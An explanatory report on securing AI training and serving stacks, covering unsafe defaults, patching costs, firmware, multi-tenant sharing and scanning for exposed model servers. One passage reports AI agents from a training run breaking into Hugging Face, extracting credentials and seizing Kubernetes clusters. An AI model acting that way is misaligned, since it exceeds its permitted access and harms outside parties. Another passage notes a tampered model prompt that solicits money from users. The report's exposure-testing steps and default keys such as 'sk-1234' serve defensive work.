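# Securing AI training and serving infrastructure: specialised hardware, unsafe defaults and pipeline scanning

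## The parts of an AI training and serving stack

An AI training and serving stack is the hardware and software an organisation uses to train machine-learning models and run them for users. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called weights, until the model does well on a large body of data. Serving, or inference, runs the finished model on new input. Both need the same costly processors, so they often share machines, networks and storage.

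Securing such a stack involves much of the same work as securing any other group of servers, but more parties have a stake in it. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on AI systems, lists the hardware manufacturer, the platform owner, the developers of third-party software, and the separate owners of the training data, the model and the users' queries. The software is also new, and its developers often wrote it for a network where every machine belongs to the same team. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) traces much of the exposure of AI services to developers who assume a trusted network and leave the operator to build one.

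### Basic security terms

A program trusts another when it acts on the other's messages or files without checking them.

Every network service listens on a port, a number that distinguishes it from other services on the same machine. The notebook program Jupyter usually uses 8888, and the model server Ollama uses 11434. The service also has a binding address, which determines where connections may come from. A service bound to 127.0.0.1 accepts connections only from the same machine, while one bound to 0.0.0.0 accepts them from every network the machine is on. Authentication verifies who is connecting, usually with a password, key or token. A tenant is a customer or team that shares infrastructure with others and should not see their data.

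Deserialization turns stored or transmitted bytes back into program objects. In some formats, such as Python's pickle, those bytes can contain instructions that run during the conversion. A CVE is a public identifier for a known software vulnerability. *Here is a GIFT* (2026), a study of data leaks in AI serving, counts 31 CVEs for vLLM, a widely used model server. A CI/CD pipeline is a series of automated steps that build, test and deploy software after each change.

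OSV's vulnerability record *PYSEC 2026 567* illustrates several of these terms. vLLM has a service that passes cached results between machines, and an operator can give it a private address. PyTorch, the machine-learning library that vLLM uses, listened on every network regardless of that address. The service also deserialized any data it received, so anyone who could connect could take over the server. Operators who followed the instructions and set a private address were still exposed unless a firewall blocked the connection.

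### The parts, from the bottom up

The accelerator, at the bottom of the stack, is a processor built for the arithmetic of machine learning, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). It has its own memory, which holds the weights and the users' data while a model runs. Firmware, the software stored on the device, controls it at the lowest level. The driver, part of the host machine's operating system, passes work from programs to the accelerator. Since large models do not fit on one accelerator, a fast internal network called the fabric connects many of them. The fabric often uses InfiniBand, a networking technology from supercomputing.

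Programs usually run in containers. A container packages a program with its libraries and keeps it apart from other programs, though all containers on a machine normally share one kernel, the core of the operating system. An ordinary container cannot use a GPU unless a toolkit gives it access. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes how the company's toolkit does this. After creating the container but before starting it, the container software calls a small program known as a hook, which reads the container's configuration and calls another tool to insert the right GPUs. The driver stays on the host, and *NVIDIA Container Runtime hook*, a manual page for the container engine Sarus, lists a working driver there as a requirement. The hook therefore acts on the host according to a configuration that the container's author can partly influence. A mistake in the hook can allow a container escape,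 in which code inside the container gains control of the machine.

A cluster scheduler decides which job runs on which machine. Kubernetes, the usual choice for web services, keeps containers running across a cluster. Slurm, which comes from scientific computing, queues batch jobs. Ray spreads a Python program over many machines, and some operators run it on top of Kubernetes.

An inference server, such as vLLM, Ollama or Triton, loads a model and answers requests to it. An LLM gateway, such as LiteLLM, forwards requests to several models, often at outside providers, and stores the API keys needed to access them.

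On the training side, researchers write and try out code in a notebook, a web page whose cells run code on the machine behind it. Anyone who can edit a notebook can therefore run commands on that machine. An experiment tracker, such as MLflow, records the settings and results of each training run. The trained models go into a model store. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer*, which describes attacks that IBM's testing team carried out for clients, divides the store into artifact storage, which keeps the files from every run, and a registry, which lists the versions fit for production.

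### The path of a user's request

For example, a company's staff might use a chat application with a model that runs on the company's own machines. The application sends each prompt to the LLM gateway with a key that identifies the application. The gateway checks this key, picks a model and forwards the request with its own key. The programs that handle the request after that generally have no independent proof of which employee is asking, so they rely on the gateway.

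The inference server may or may not check the gateway's key. Intel's *Security*, a guide to one of the company's inference containers, describes an endpoint with neither encryption nor authentication: "your access control lives in the network in front of it". vLLM offers a key, but according to vLLM's *Security*, the key protects only paths that begin with /v1, /v2 or /inference. A caller without the key can still run the same model through /invocations or stop it for everyone through /pause. An operator who tests only the main path will see the request refused and may wrongly conclude that the whole server is protected.

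Inside the server, the process that received the prompt passes it to an engine process and to workers that operate the accelerators. These processes communicate over internal sockets, which are not meant for outside use, according to a reply in the forum thread *Vllm sockets usecase (criu, k8s, checkpointing)*. When the model spans several machines, the same kind of traffic crosses a network. The PyTorch functions that carry it accept connections from anywhere, send messages unencrypted and, for speed, include no authorization, so only the isolation of the network protects the traffic.

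A worker then passes the computation to the driver, which passes it to the accelerator. Neither the driver nor the accelerator can identify which user a piece of data belongs to. *Here is a GIFT* demonstrates the consequence with an attack in which a compromised serving program starts harmless GPU routines with manipulated parameters, and the GPU runs them like any others. The serving program is therefore largely responsible for keeping users' data separate, and an attacker who takes it over can remove that protection.

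The answer travels back the same way, but copies of the request can remain in logs. On 18 March 2026 LiteLLM reported that one logging feature could record callers' complete request headers, including API keys, in plain text. Administrators could see these headers in the gateway's spending logs, as could anyone with access to the monitoring system that received the gateway's traces. The gateway's security therefore also depends on the programs that store its logs.

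### The path of a training job

A training job begins with code written in a notebook or fetched from a source repository. The researcher submits it to a scheduler, and schedulers differ in what proof of identity they require.

On a Slurm cluster, the request carries a credential containing the researcher's user and group numbers. The controller accepts it because the machine that issued it has the same secret key. *Authentication Plugins*, documentation from Slurm's developer SchedMD, requires this key on the controller, the accounting database and every compute node. Anyone who copies the key from one of these machines can, in effect, pose as any user of the cluster.

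According to Ray's *Security*, anyone who can reach the ports of its dashboard or job service can run code on the cluster, and attackers have hijacked whole Ray clusters this way. Ray added built-in token authentication only in version 2.52.0, and its developers recommend using it in addition to network isolation, not instead of it. Ray also does not isolate jobs in the same cluster from one another. Kubernetes can divide a cluster into namespaces, one for each team, but Google Cloud considers this sufficient for Ray only where the teams run trusted code and trust each other with their data.

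Once the scheduler has picked the machines, the toolkit's hook gives the containers access to the GPUs, and the containers start. The workers read training data from storage, using credentials from their environment, and exchange intermediate results over the fabric, again usually without authentication. They write copies of the model to artifact storage and report results to the experiment tracker. Someone then promotes the best version to the registry, and an inference server loads it.

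The training path joins the request path at this last hop, because the inference server trusts the file. Hawkins describes how an intruder with write access to the storage behind Amazon's or Microsoft's training platform can replace a model's pickle file with one that contains commands, which run when the model is next deployed. The intruder does not have to attack the inference server, and a firewall around it does not help if the server fetches the file itself.

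### What attackers want, and what the losses cost

Amazon's network of decoy servers recorded a rise of about 800 per cent in attempted attacks on AI systems within six months, according to Boero (2026), in *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*. Decoys record only attempts, so we can infer little from this figure about how many real systems were compromised.

Stolen computing time is the easiest thing for intruders to turn into money. They can use it to mine cryptocurrency, as they did through hijacked AI gateways in a case reported in *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026). They can also use the victim's paid access to models, a practice known as LLMjacking. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) puts the damage at hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent cloud bills. According to Google's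 findings, as reported in *LLMjacking* (David, 2026), some victims ran up more than $100,000 in a single day, and some reached $1 million before the access ended. One reseller, which Google believes runs on stolen keys, offers unlimited use for about $60 a month.

Victims often learn that an API key has been misused from the bill, which can come late. In March 2026 thieves took an API key from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and used $600,000 worth of credits. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* that nobody noticed for weeks. This may be partly because METR was not paying for the tokens. Some attackers aim to run up the victim's costs, which the security company CrowdStrike calls "cost harvesting" in findings summarised by Business Standard (2026).

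Losing user data differs from other losses because the owner cannot undo a leak. Prompts can contain medical records, financial documents and personal details. Data can also leak without an attacker. In 2023, a bug in ChatGPT's serving system exposed users' data to other users. After a leak, the owner has to work out whose data leaked and tell those users. This is hard without good logs, but the logs may hold the same data.

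Model weights contain the results of all the training the owner paid for, and anyone with read access can copy them. The owner can't revoke a stolen model as they could a stolen key. A thief can use the model to build a competing service or study it to find inputs that evade it, which matters most for models that detect fraud or malware. Attackers can also tamper with models. The decoy servers in *OllamaDrama* (2026) recorded attempts to make them download unknown models, and one attacker rewrote a model's standing instructions so that it would ask its users for money.

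Finally, programs use cloud credentials to rent machines, read storage and call other services. The harm from a theft depends on what the stolen credentials give access to, and it includes the work of replacing every credential the intruder might have read.

### Why one stolen credential reaches further

AI services hold many keys to other services, and a gateway is designed to hold them. Training code needs access to data, repositories and the tracker, and people under time pressure paste passwords into notebooks. In one of Hawkins's scenarios, the attacker starts from a data scientist's workstation and finds the login for a cloud training platform. A notebook there contains the tracker's password in plain text, which the attacker uses to download the company's models. Every login is valid, so there are no obvious grounds for any of the services to reject it.

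Software also copies credentials automatically. When vLLM runs across several machines, it can use Ray to start its workers, and it then sends them every environment variable of the main process apart from a short list of exceptions. Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and operators commonly store keys in them. A storage key given only to the main server may therefore end up on every GPU machine. Operators can use a file to list variables that vLLM should not copy, but they have to know that the copying happens.

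Cloud machines also have their own identity. A program on a rented machine can often request a temporary token from the provider's metadata service, at a fixed internal address. The token carries whatever permissions the operator gave the machine. Attackers have automated this step. Between May and July 2026, Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy gateway received 601 requests from three sources carrying a credential-collecting program. If it had run, the program would have searched the memory of other processes for about 80 named variables, requested the machine's cloud identity, and used that identity to open the company's secret stores. A later version also queried Kubernetes. Three sources and one decoy are too few to show how common such tools are, but the program's design shows that the attackers had planned the whole route from a gateway to the cloud account behind it.

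An attacker can gain the same reach by compromising the people who make the software. On 24 March 2026, two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared in Python's public package index after a maintainer's account was reportedly compromised. According to CircleCI's *Reminder*, they collected environment variables, cloud credentials and SSH keys (used to log in to servers) whenever Python started on an affected machine, even if no program used LiteLLM. In October, LiteLLM's own release pipeline published another credential-stealing version. Replacing stolen credentials does not always end such an incident. The makers of Trivy, a security scanner, replaced theirs after a theft early in 2026, but not all at once. Trend Micro describes how attackers used credentials that still worked to plant malicious code in Trivy's releases.

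### The order of work

These dependencies determine the order in which to harden a stack. A defender first needs to know the constraints, because the hardware and its drivers limit what anyone can test, patch or share safely. The next step is to inventory what outsiders can reach, since an open control interface can undo any protection behind it. Correcting the unsafe defaults then closes those openings, including the ones on internal ports that an outside scan misses. Separating tenants comes after that, because isolating two teams does little while both can submit code to the same unauthenticated scheduler. The last step is to build checks into the CI/CD pipeline, so that the next upgrade or copied configuration file does not restore the old settings, and to secure the pipeline itself, which holds its own credentials.

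## Why specialised hardware is hard to test, patch and share safely

Operators of accelerators often can't test an update on spare hardware before installing it, as a company with ordinary web servers can, because a spare cluster is expensive and downtime on the main one costs money. The layers of software also depend on one another's versions, and the owner of a GPU can't inspect most of its firmware. Operators therefore have reasons to put off updates, and the same pressure to save money and time leads them to share machines widely and leave out protections that slow the work.

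### The cost of testing and of stopping

Gould (2026), in *GPUs, the next frontier for security professionals*, puts the price of one H100, a common NVIDIA data-centre GPU, at $30,000 to $40,000, and a cluster of 2,048 at more than $70 million. Even a test cluster of 32 would need about $1 million of GPUs, plus servers and a network. Gould works for a company that sells security software for GPUs, but these prices are easy to check.

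An operator could instead rent a test cluster for the few days it is needed. In early 2026, however, providers had sold out of on-demand capacity for every type of GPU, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* by the chip and data-centre research firm SemiAnalysis. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose by almost 40 per cent between October 2025 and March 2026. Providers were advertising on-demand H100s again by October 2026, so the shortage may have eased, though an advertised price doesn't guarantee that a machine is available. A rented cluster may also have different network cards and firmware, in which case the operator is testing a different system from its own.

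Patching is also disruptive because a large training job divides one calculation among many machines, which have to exchange results before any of them can continue. Meta (2024), describing how it maintains its clusters, calls even a slightly slow host extremely damaging because the others wait for it. If the job can't continue without a machine that is removed for an update, the other machines have to stop too, and the job has to restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress, and repeat any work done since the last save.

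Meta has more than 30 kinds of maintenance operation and updates 50 different components, so its clusters are always partway through some change. This is good evidence about the largest operators but weaker evidence about others. Meta says operators of smaller environments can often upgrade the whole cluster in a single maintenance window.

### What a patch costs: a worked example

Suppose an operator rents 2,048 GPUs at $3 per GPU-hour, has enough paid work to fill all of them, and must take each machine out of service for four hours to install an update. The $3 price lies between two October 2026 measures in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), which gives $2.74 for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised rates. The index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* was $2.80 to $2.83 in the first three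 months of that year.

Stopping the whole cluster for four hours costs about $24,600 (2,048 GPUs × 4 hours × $3 per GPU-hour). A permanent 32-GPU test copy costs about $841,000 a year (32 GPUs × 8,760 hours × $3). At the two October prices, the stop would cost between $22,400 and $28,900, and the test copy between $768,000 and $990,000 a year.

The test copy therefore costs as much as 34 full stops, but it adds only 1.6 per cent to the main cluster's rent of about $53.8 million a year. A bad update that keeps all 2,048 GPUs down for a day wastes about $147,000, so the copy pays for itself if it prevents six such days a year. An operator with 64 GPUs would have to increase its rental bill by half to get the same copy, which few could justify.

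A rolling update takes a few machines out at a time while the rest keep working. Each machine is still out for four hours, so the direct cost is again $24,600. Suppose the operator divides the cluster into 16 groups of 128 GPUs, and a training job that can run on the remaining machines needs 15 minutes to save, restart and reload whenever the set of machines changes. The 17 changes, including the return of the last group, cost about another $24,600 in total. A serving system can avoid most of this added cost by sending requests to other machines. Updating the groups one at a time takes 64 hours, and the last group remains vulnerable for most of that time.

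| Approach | Cost in the example | Faults it reveals | Faults it misses or reveals late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | $24,600 per update, plus one restart | Failed installations, and faults that appear only when the whole cluster works together, if the operator tests it before reopening | It reveals everything late, since every machine has already changed and going back needs a second stop |
| Rolling update | $24,600 per update, plus up to about $24,600 in restarts | Faults under real work, while they affect few machines; conflicts between old and new versions | Faults that need many updated machines at once |
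| Test copy of 32 GPUs | $841,000 a year, in addition to the update itself | Failed installations, mismatched drivers, containers that don't start, wrong results in small jobs | Faults that appear only at scale, or on hardware the copy lacks |

Meta's engineers found a fault that a test copy would miss. ZenML's *Scaling AI Network Infrastructure for Large Language Model Training* (2025), a summary of a talk by two of them, describes a job in which one data centre ran 30 per cent slower than it should have. The engineers could reproduce the slowdown only with at least 8,000 GPUs. New firmware on that data centre's network cards had different settings from the rest of the fleet, and correcting them recovered about 10 per cent. The rest of the loss came from monitoring tools that slowed the same cards. Testing the firmware on a 32-GPU copy, or even on the entire cluster in the example, would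 not have revealed the problem.

The example leaves out staff time, penalties owed to customers and the cost of a break-in through the unpatched flaw, which could easily be the largest of the three. Stolen AI credentials have cost some victims more than $100,000 in a day, about four times the cost of the full stop.

### Versions that have to match

CUDA, NVIDIA's software for general-purpose computing on its GPUs, connects the driver with a framework such as PyTorch. Developers build each framework release for particular CUDA versions. Each CUDA version needs a recent enough driver, and a driver may need certain firmware on the card. The container toolkit also depends on the host's driver. An operator may therefore have to change two or three layers to get a security fix in one.

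If the driver is too old for the CUDA version in a container, programs usually fail at once with an error or can't find a GPU. Mismatched firmware can instead leave everything working but slower, as it did at Meta, and an operator who doesn't record normal speeds before an update may not notice.

In Meta's experience, strict incompatibility rarely occurs outside the CUDA version. The company still tries to keep its machines alike, because differences between them make faults harder to trace. It keeps the CUDA library, which is inside the job's container, identical across all the machines in a job, and changes the lower layers, including the driver, gradually. A new CUDA version may require a new driver, which must then be installed on every machine before the containers are updated. To make these changes safely, Meta needed special monitoring, careful tests of the lower layers and close work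 with its vendors. Smaller operators may have none of these.

Version coupling also doesn't explain every outdated component. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article on neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs), reports that some machines in 2026 still had a container-escape flaw that NVIDIA had fixed in its toolkit in 2025. Operators can normally upgrade the toolkit without changing CUDA or the framework.

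### Firmware the owner can't inspect

The owner of a server can list the programs running on its main processor and install software to monitor them, but most of this software can't monitor what happens inside a GPU or a network card with its own processor. The manufacturer supplies these devices' firmware as a compiled file, usually without the source code. The owner can check the firmware's version and often its signature, but has to rely on the manufacturer to find and fix its flaws.

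Reinstalling the host's operating system doesn't remove changes that attackers have made to the hardware's firmware. Gould calls this a "forever compromise" and presents CVE-2024-0146, a flaw in NVIDIA's software for sharing a GPU among virtual machines, as a way to write to the firmware. His slides don't describe anyone doing so. The same risk applies to DPUs, which are network cards with their own processor and operating system. Nanos and colleagues point out that a DPU keeps its software when a provider wipes the server for the next customer, but they don't report an infection.

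Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, also raise the possibility that someone tampers with an accelerator before delivery, citing academic research on what hidden circuits could do. We therefore have good reason to think firmware attacks are possible and would be hard to detect, but little evidence about how often they happen. An absence of known cases would be more reassuring if owners had better ways to detect them.

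The usual remedy is attestation, in which a device produces a signed record of the firmware it started with and the owner compares that record with the manufacturer's published values. Attestation can reveal altered firmware, but not a flaw in the genuine version. Each firmware update also changes the expected values. If nobody records the new ones, healthy machines fail the check, and staff may start to ignore the failures.

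### Pressure to share machines

A rented GPU costs the same whether it is busy or idle. At $3 an hour, a GPU that is busy half the time costs $6 for each hour of useful work, so operators have a strong reason to put several teams or customers on one machine. A flaw in one team's program can then expose the others. Sharing also makes patching harder, since operators need to find a time for updates that suits everyone on the machine.

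*Infrastructure*, a chapter of an online book on AI security, attributes three habits to the scarcity of GPUs: teams share clusters across projects, put off patches because downtime is costly, and give broad access so that nobody has to wait for computing time. This explanation is plausible, but the chapter supports it with argument rather than data. Nanos and colleagues found providers that relied on containers alone to separate customers, which confirms that risky sharing happens but doesn't establish why.

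At one provider, however, they could see other customers' usage figures, and many of the GPUs were idle. Machines can therefore be hard to rent even when many are idle. Idle time is a good opportunity to patch, but a provider can't always use it, because the customer has paid for the machine and may control its operating system.

Before sharing a machine, the operator should weigh the money saved against the harm a leak between its users would cause. Two teams that already have access to the same data risk little by sharing. For unrelated customers, the cheapest safe arrangement is often to give each one whole machines and accept some idle hours.

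### Protection left out for speed

Machines in a training job exchange messages constantly, and encryption takes processor time and can delay each message. PyTorch leaves this traffic unprotected for that reason, and its *SECURITY.md* warns that anyone with access to the network can run code with the privileges of the PyTorch user. XGBoost's *Security disclosure* records the same choice by the developers of that machine-learning library, who decided not to support TLS, the standard way to encrypt and authenticate a connection, in the module that exchanges results between workers.

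Programs built on these libraries inherit the weakness. vLLM's documentation repeats PyTorch's warning and advises operators to isolate the network, but an operator who installs only vLLM may not know about the PyTorch module that makes this necessary.

Developers clearly left out protection for the sake of speed. How much speed they gained is less clear, because neither project includes a measurement with its warning. The slowdown from encryption probably depends on the size of the messages, the network and whether the network card can do the encryption itself. An operator can measure it by running the same job with and without an encrypted connection between the machines and comparing the time per training step. If the difference is small, encryption is a practical second layer of protection behind the isolated network.

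The designs also suit scientific computing. In a traditional research cluster, administrators know the users and keep outsiders off the compute network, so checking every message brings little benefit. Slurm's shared key rests on a similar assumption. XGBoost's developers describe it as a numeric library and build its communication around operations such as allreduce, which combines results from all workers and has long been common on supercomputers. AI software therefore probably inherited the assumption of a trusted network along with these methods. The developers cite speed, not tradition, as the reason for their designs, but both explanations could be true.

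The assumption fails when the same software moves to a cloud network shared by several customers, or to a company network that any infected laptop can reach. The program still runs as usual, so the operator can only discover the problem by trying to connect from a machine that should have no access.

### Whether the number of flaws is rising

These obstacles matter more when operators have to patch often. Nanos and colleagues examined the number of CVEs published for software used in GPU clusters. They expected a sharp increase, because AI models had become much better at finding flaws and Anthropic and OpenAI had both started programmes to look for them.

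They found a surge in CVEs for NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software, but no clear rise for most of the other software they examined. One chart, covering NVIDIA's GPU driver, CUDA, PyTorch, Kubernetes and the container program Docker, showed no general upward trend. August 2026 was on course for the Linux kernel's highest monthly count since its developers began to issue their own CVE numbers, but June was close to the median, and the overall change was not statistically significant. Members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme published significantly more CVEs than a comparison group.

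Several explanations fit the surge in CVEs at NVIDIA and AMD. AI tools may be finding flaws that were always there, and AI developers would be among the first to use such tools. Nanos and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation, that these products now change faster, which introduces more flaws, and have more users to find them. Programmers who write code with AI might also be adding new flaws. CVE counts can't distinguish between these explanations, because a CVE records that a flaw was published, not how long it had existed or how it was found.

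The flat counts elsewhere are also ambiguous. Human reviewers have more reports than they can handle, so publication may lag behind discovery. Some developers may also see little point in disclosure if anyone with the same model can find the same flaw. But Nanos and colleagues checked whether engineers were increasingly skipping disclosure and merging fixes directly, and found no sign of it.

The positive results also deserve some caution. Glasswing members have an incentive to publicise their fixes, and many of the article's tests, by its own account, showed nothing, which makes it more likely that some of the positive results are due to chance. The surge also seems to depend on which NVIDIA software is counted, since two of the company's products appear in the flat chart. Totals give a minor crash the same weight as a container escape.

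More published flaws in GPU software mean more updates for cluster operators to assess, and the cause of the increase makes little difference to their work over the next month. Updates to this software are also the most likely to stop a job.

### Whether AI infrastructure is a special case

Security specialists disagree about whether these clusters need their own security methods. Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories, argue that specialised hardware and software create vulnerabilities that ordinary security assessments often miss. In one of their examples, an attacker extracts a complete model by reading the unencrypted traffic between a computer's CPU and its GPU. Gould similarly argues for monitoring the GPU itself, which most security software treats as a black box.

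*Infrastructure* takes the opposite view, that AI infrastructure is cloud infrastructure with a different mix of resources: "The GPU doesn't change the threat model." It argues that an inference server needs the same access controls as a web server, and that a training cluster needs the same network separation as any other system. The chapter warns that treating AI as special gives teams an excuse to skip the company's normal security review. It also asserts that most AI security incidents are infrastructure incidents, but it gives no count, and its main example is an illustrative story about a healthcare company.

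Real incidents better support this view. Attackers took over Ray clusters through job services that required no password. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI training run broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Nanos and colleagues recount that the agents manipulated a data-processing program into revealing its credentials and later gained control of several Kubernetes clusters, which had no rule to reject containers with dangerous privileges. None of these steps depended on a GPU. When Nanos and colleagues ran their own tests of GPU providers, they needed only publicly known flaws, some more than three years old.

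Those tests also revealed faults that a web-server checklist would not include, such as missing keys on InfiniBand fabrics and a DPU that a customer could reach from the server. Smith and Ingram's examples include ordinary problems, such as a malicious Python package with the same name as one that PyTorch used. Their attack on GPU traffic requires physical access to the machine, so it matters little to most operators. Gould complains that the rush to scale is making companies forget ten years of cloud security lessons, a complaint that would fit in *Infrastructure*.

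The evidence favours ordinary causes, but it comes mostly from where they are easy to see. Internet scans can find servers without passwords, and decoy servers record attempts to exploit them. Neither method can detect an intruder who moves through a fabric or changes a DPU, so we should not conclude that such attacks are rare.

An operator can apply the company's normal security standard to the AI cluster without exceptions, then extend it to the fabric, DPUs, GPU firmware and container toolkit, which it has never covered. If the standard omits these components, that suggests someone treated the cluster as just another group of servers.

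### A patching procedure

Nanos and colleagues found that only a few of the GPU providers they tested tracked security bulletins automatically. Most of the others patched on a fixed cycle of a month or longer. The following procedure starts a patch cycle when a vendor announces a flaw, rather than on a fixed schedule.

1. Arrange early notice. Subscribe to the security bulletins of every vendor in the stack, including the makers of the servers and network cards, and name a person who reads them. GPU providers should also apply to NVIDIA's embargo programme, which tells members about flaws before publication so that they can prepare. Membership costs staff time and requires secrecy. It may also buy less time than it used to, because other people with capable AI models may find the same flaw during the embargo. If the first notice of a serious flaw comes from a customer or the news, this step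 has failed.

2. Keep a list of minimum versions for the driver, CUDA, the container toolkit, the container software and all firmware, and compare every machine with it daily. SemiAnalysis publishes such a list and a free tool, cmax, that checks a cluster against it. The check has to cover each layer in each environment. On Microsoft's Azure, Nanos and colleagues found container software that met the minimum on the Kubernetes service, while the NVIDIA driver was too old there and on the Slurm cluster. The check should also read the version that is running, since a newly installed driver may not take effect until the machine restarts.

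3. Try the update on a test copy with the same hardware, firmware and container images as the main cluster. Start a container, run a short training job across several machines, send requests to a model, and compare the results and speed with those from before the update. Then go back to the old version once, to make sure that this works. An operator who can't afford a permanent copy can take two machines out of the main cluster for a day. At $3 per GPU-hour, two servers with eight GPUs each cost $1,152. Two machines can reveal a failed installation or a mismatched driver, but hardly any fault that depends on scale.

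4. Roll the update out in stages, beginning with a group small enough to lose. Check each machine before it returns to work, and keep the CUDA version the same within any one job. Meta stops a rollout automatically when too few spare machines remain, and it withdraws upgrades that fail. According to @Scale's *Maintaining Large Scale AI Capacity @Meta*, a summary of a conference talk, Meta also worked with NVIDIA on deep health checks that let it install critical upgrades continuously. A smaller operator can start with a fixed test job and a rule that anything more than, for example, 5 per cent slower than before stops the rollout. If the limit is too strict, normal variation will keep stopping it. A limit that is too loose would let a slow machine back into a job, where it delays all the others.

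5. Set a deadline by severity before the next flaw appears, so that nobody has to argue about it while a paid job is running. A reasonable starting point is two days for a flaw that attackers already use or that lets one tenant reach another, two weeks for other serious flaws, and the next regular update for the rest. The deadline also decides the method. The rolling update in the worked example takes 64 hours, so a two-day deadline requires larger groups or a full stop. If the operator can't meet a deadline, a named manager should approve the delay in writing, with an end date and a temporary protection, such as closing the affected port or refusing container images from outside. A growing list of expired exceptions shows that the deadlines exist only on paper.

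## Finding exposed services and signs of abuse

An operator can patch and protect only the services it knows about. AI services are easy to lose track of, because a researcher can rent a GPU server in minutes, install a model for a test and forget to switch the server off. An inventory lists every AI service with its owner and records whether outsiders can use it. Companies build inventories with much the same methods as internet-wide surveys, so the mistakes that distort survey counts can also distort an inventory.

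### An inventory procedure

Operators should scan only machines they are responsible for. Some cloud providers also restrict scans of rented machines, so operators should check their provider's rules first.

1. List owners and cloud accounts. Ask each team which models, notebooks, gateways and schedulers it runs, then compare the answers with invoices from cloud and GPU providers and with staff expense claims. Record who owns each service and who should be able to reach it. Most of the cost is staff time spent chasing answers. If a later scan finds a machine without an owner, the list was incomplete.

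2. Collect every address, including IPv6 addresses, domain names, proxies, and tunnels that make a private machine reachable from the internet. Public certificate logs help, because they record the domain names that have received a certificate. Intruder, a security company, found just over 2 million hosts by searching such logs for names like ai.* and llm.*, and an operator can search them for its own domains. The logs miss servers without a name. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, found more than 210,000 exposed AI services with no valid domain, so the operator should also export the address list from each cloud account.

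3. Scan from outside. Use a connection separate from the company's network, such as a mobile hotspot without a VPN, and scan all 65,535 TCP ports. In Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025), a survey by a company that scans the whole internet, more than a quarter of Ollama servers were on a port other than the usual 11434. At 1,000 probes a second, a full scan of 200 addresses takes about 3.6 hours. A port that doesn't answer may still be open to others, since the firewall may have blocked only the scanner. To test the scan itself, put a harmless page on an unusual port and make sure the scan finds it.

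4. Scan from inside. Repeat the scan from an office laptop, from a container in the cluster and from any network that contractors or customers use. On each machine, also list the ports on which programs are listening. Reading the firewall's settings is not enough. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, warns that Docker routes traffic around ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, so a port that ufw seems to block may be open.

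5. Identify each service by its response. Request its front page and compare the title, headers and text with those of known software. An Ollama server, for example, answers with the words "Ollama is running". Even a standard port can mislead, because vLLM and Ray Serve both usually use 8000, while llama.cpp and the chat interface Open WebUI share 8080. A proxy may remove the identifying headers, in which case the owner has to say what is behind it.

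6. Test each service without a credential, starting with a request that only reads. For Ollama, `curl -m 5 ADDRESS:11434/api/tags` asks for the list of models. If the reply contains "models", the server is open, even if the list is empty. A refusal, usually with code 401 or 403, covers only the path tested, as with vLLM's key, so the owner should try each path the server offers, except those that stop the server or delete something.

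7. Test the example credentials from the software's documentation. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that 294 of 3,074 exposed LiteLLM gateways accepted the example administrator key sk-1234, according to The Hacker News (2026), in *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key*. A test that sends no key would wrongly pass all 294.

8. Repeat the scans and investigate every difference. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, reports that decoy AI servers received their first malicious request within five hours. A monthly scan could therefore miss an exposure for weeks. A daily outside scan of the usual ports and a weekly scan of all ports is a reasonable compromise for most operators.

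### Why counts of Ollama servers differ

By default, Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine, and its developers leave authentication to a separate proxy. Changing the binding address can therefore open a server to everyone. Published counts of exposed Ollama servers since September 2025 range from 1,139 to about 300,000.

In a survey that month, Censys found Ollama on 21,100 hosts, more than half of them in one Amazon network. Over 70 per cent of the hosts there offered 49 or more services, while no host at the provider Hetzner offered more than 26. Few real servers run that many services, so Censys concluded that many of the Amazon hosts were honeypots, decoys that record what attackers do. After it removed every host with more than 45 services, about 10,600 remained. It then sent two short prompts to the models on the remaining hosts, and about 1,500 hosts answered at least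 one. Some of the others may have been too slow to answer in time, so 1,500 is a minimum.

Also in September 2025, Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* found just over 1,100 servers using Shodan, a searchable index of internet-connected devices. About 20 per cent had models that outsiders could use. The rest were "dormant" and ran no model, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of LLM servers left exposed online*. Cisco's total was about a ninth of Censys' filtered count, so the Shodan search probably missed most exposed servers.

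The largest claim of growth comes from *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack, 2026), which repeated the Shodan search in April 2026, found more than 25,000 servers, and described a 22-fold increase over Cisco's figure of 1,139. It attributes some of the difference to better indexing. Censys' data suggests that better indexing explains most of it, because 25,000 is only about 18 per cent more than the 21,100 hosts Censys found before removing decoys. Even that 18 per cent doesn't measure growth, since Shodan and Censys index hosts differently.

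SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, reports 175,108 hosts, which is the total number of addresses seen over 293 days. Of these, 36 per cent appeared only once, and a persistent core of about 23,000 produced most of the observations. Home internet connections often change address, so the total may count some machines several times. The core is a better guide to how many servers are open at one time.

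The remaining counts used other definitions. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* counts only servers that require no authentication. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the security company Cyera estimated roughly 300,000 exposed servers in May 2026, when it disclosed a memory leak in Ollama. Six months later, the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open servers and read their model lists.

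| Ollama servers | Time window | Method | Test for authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
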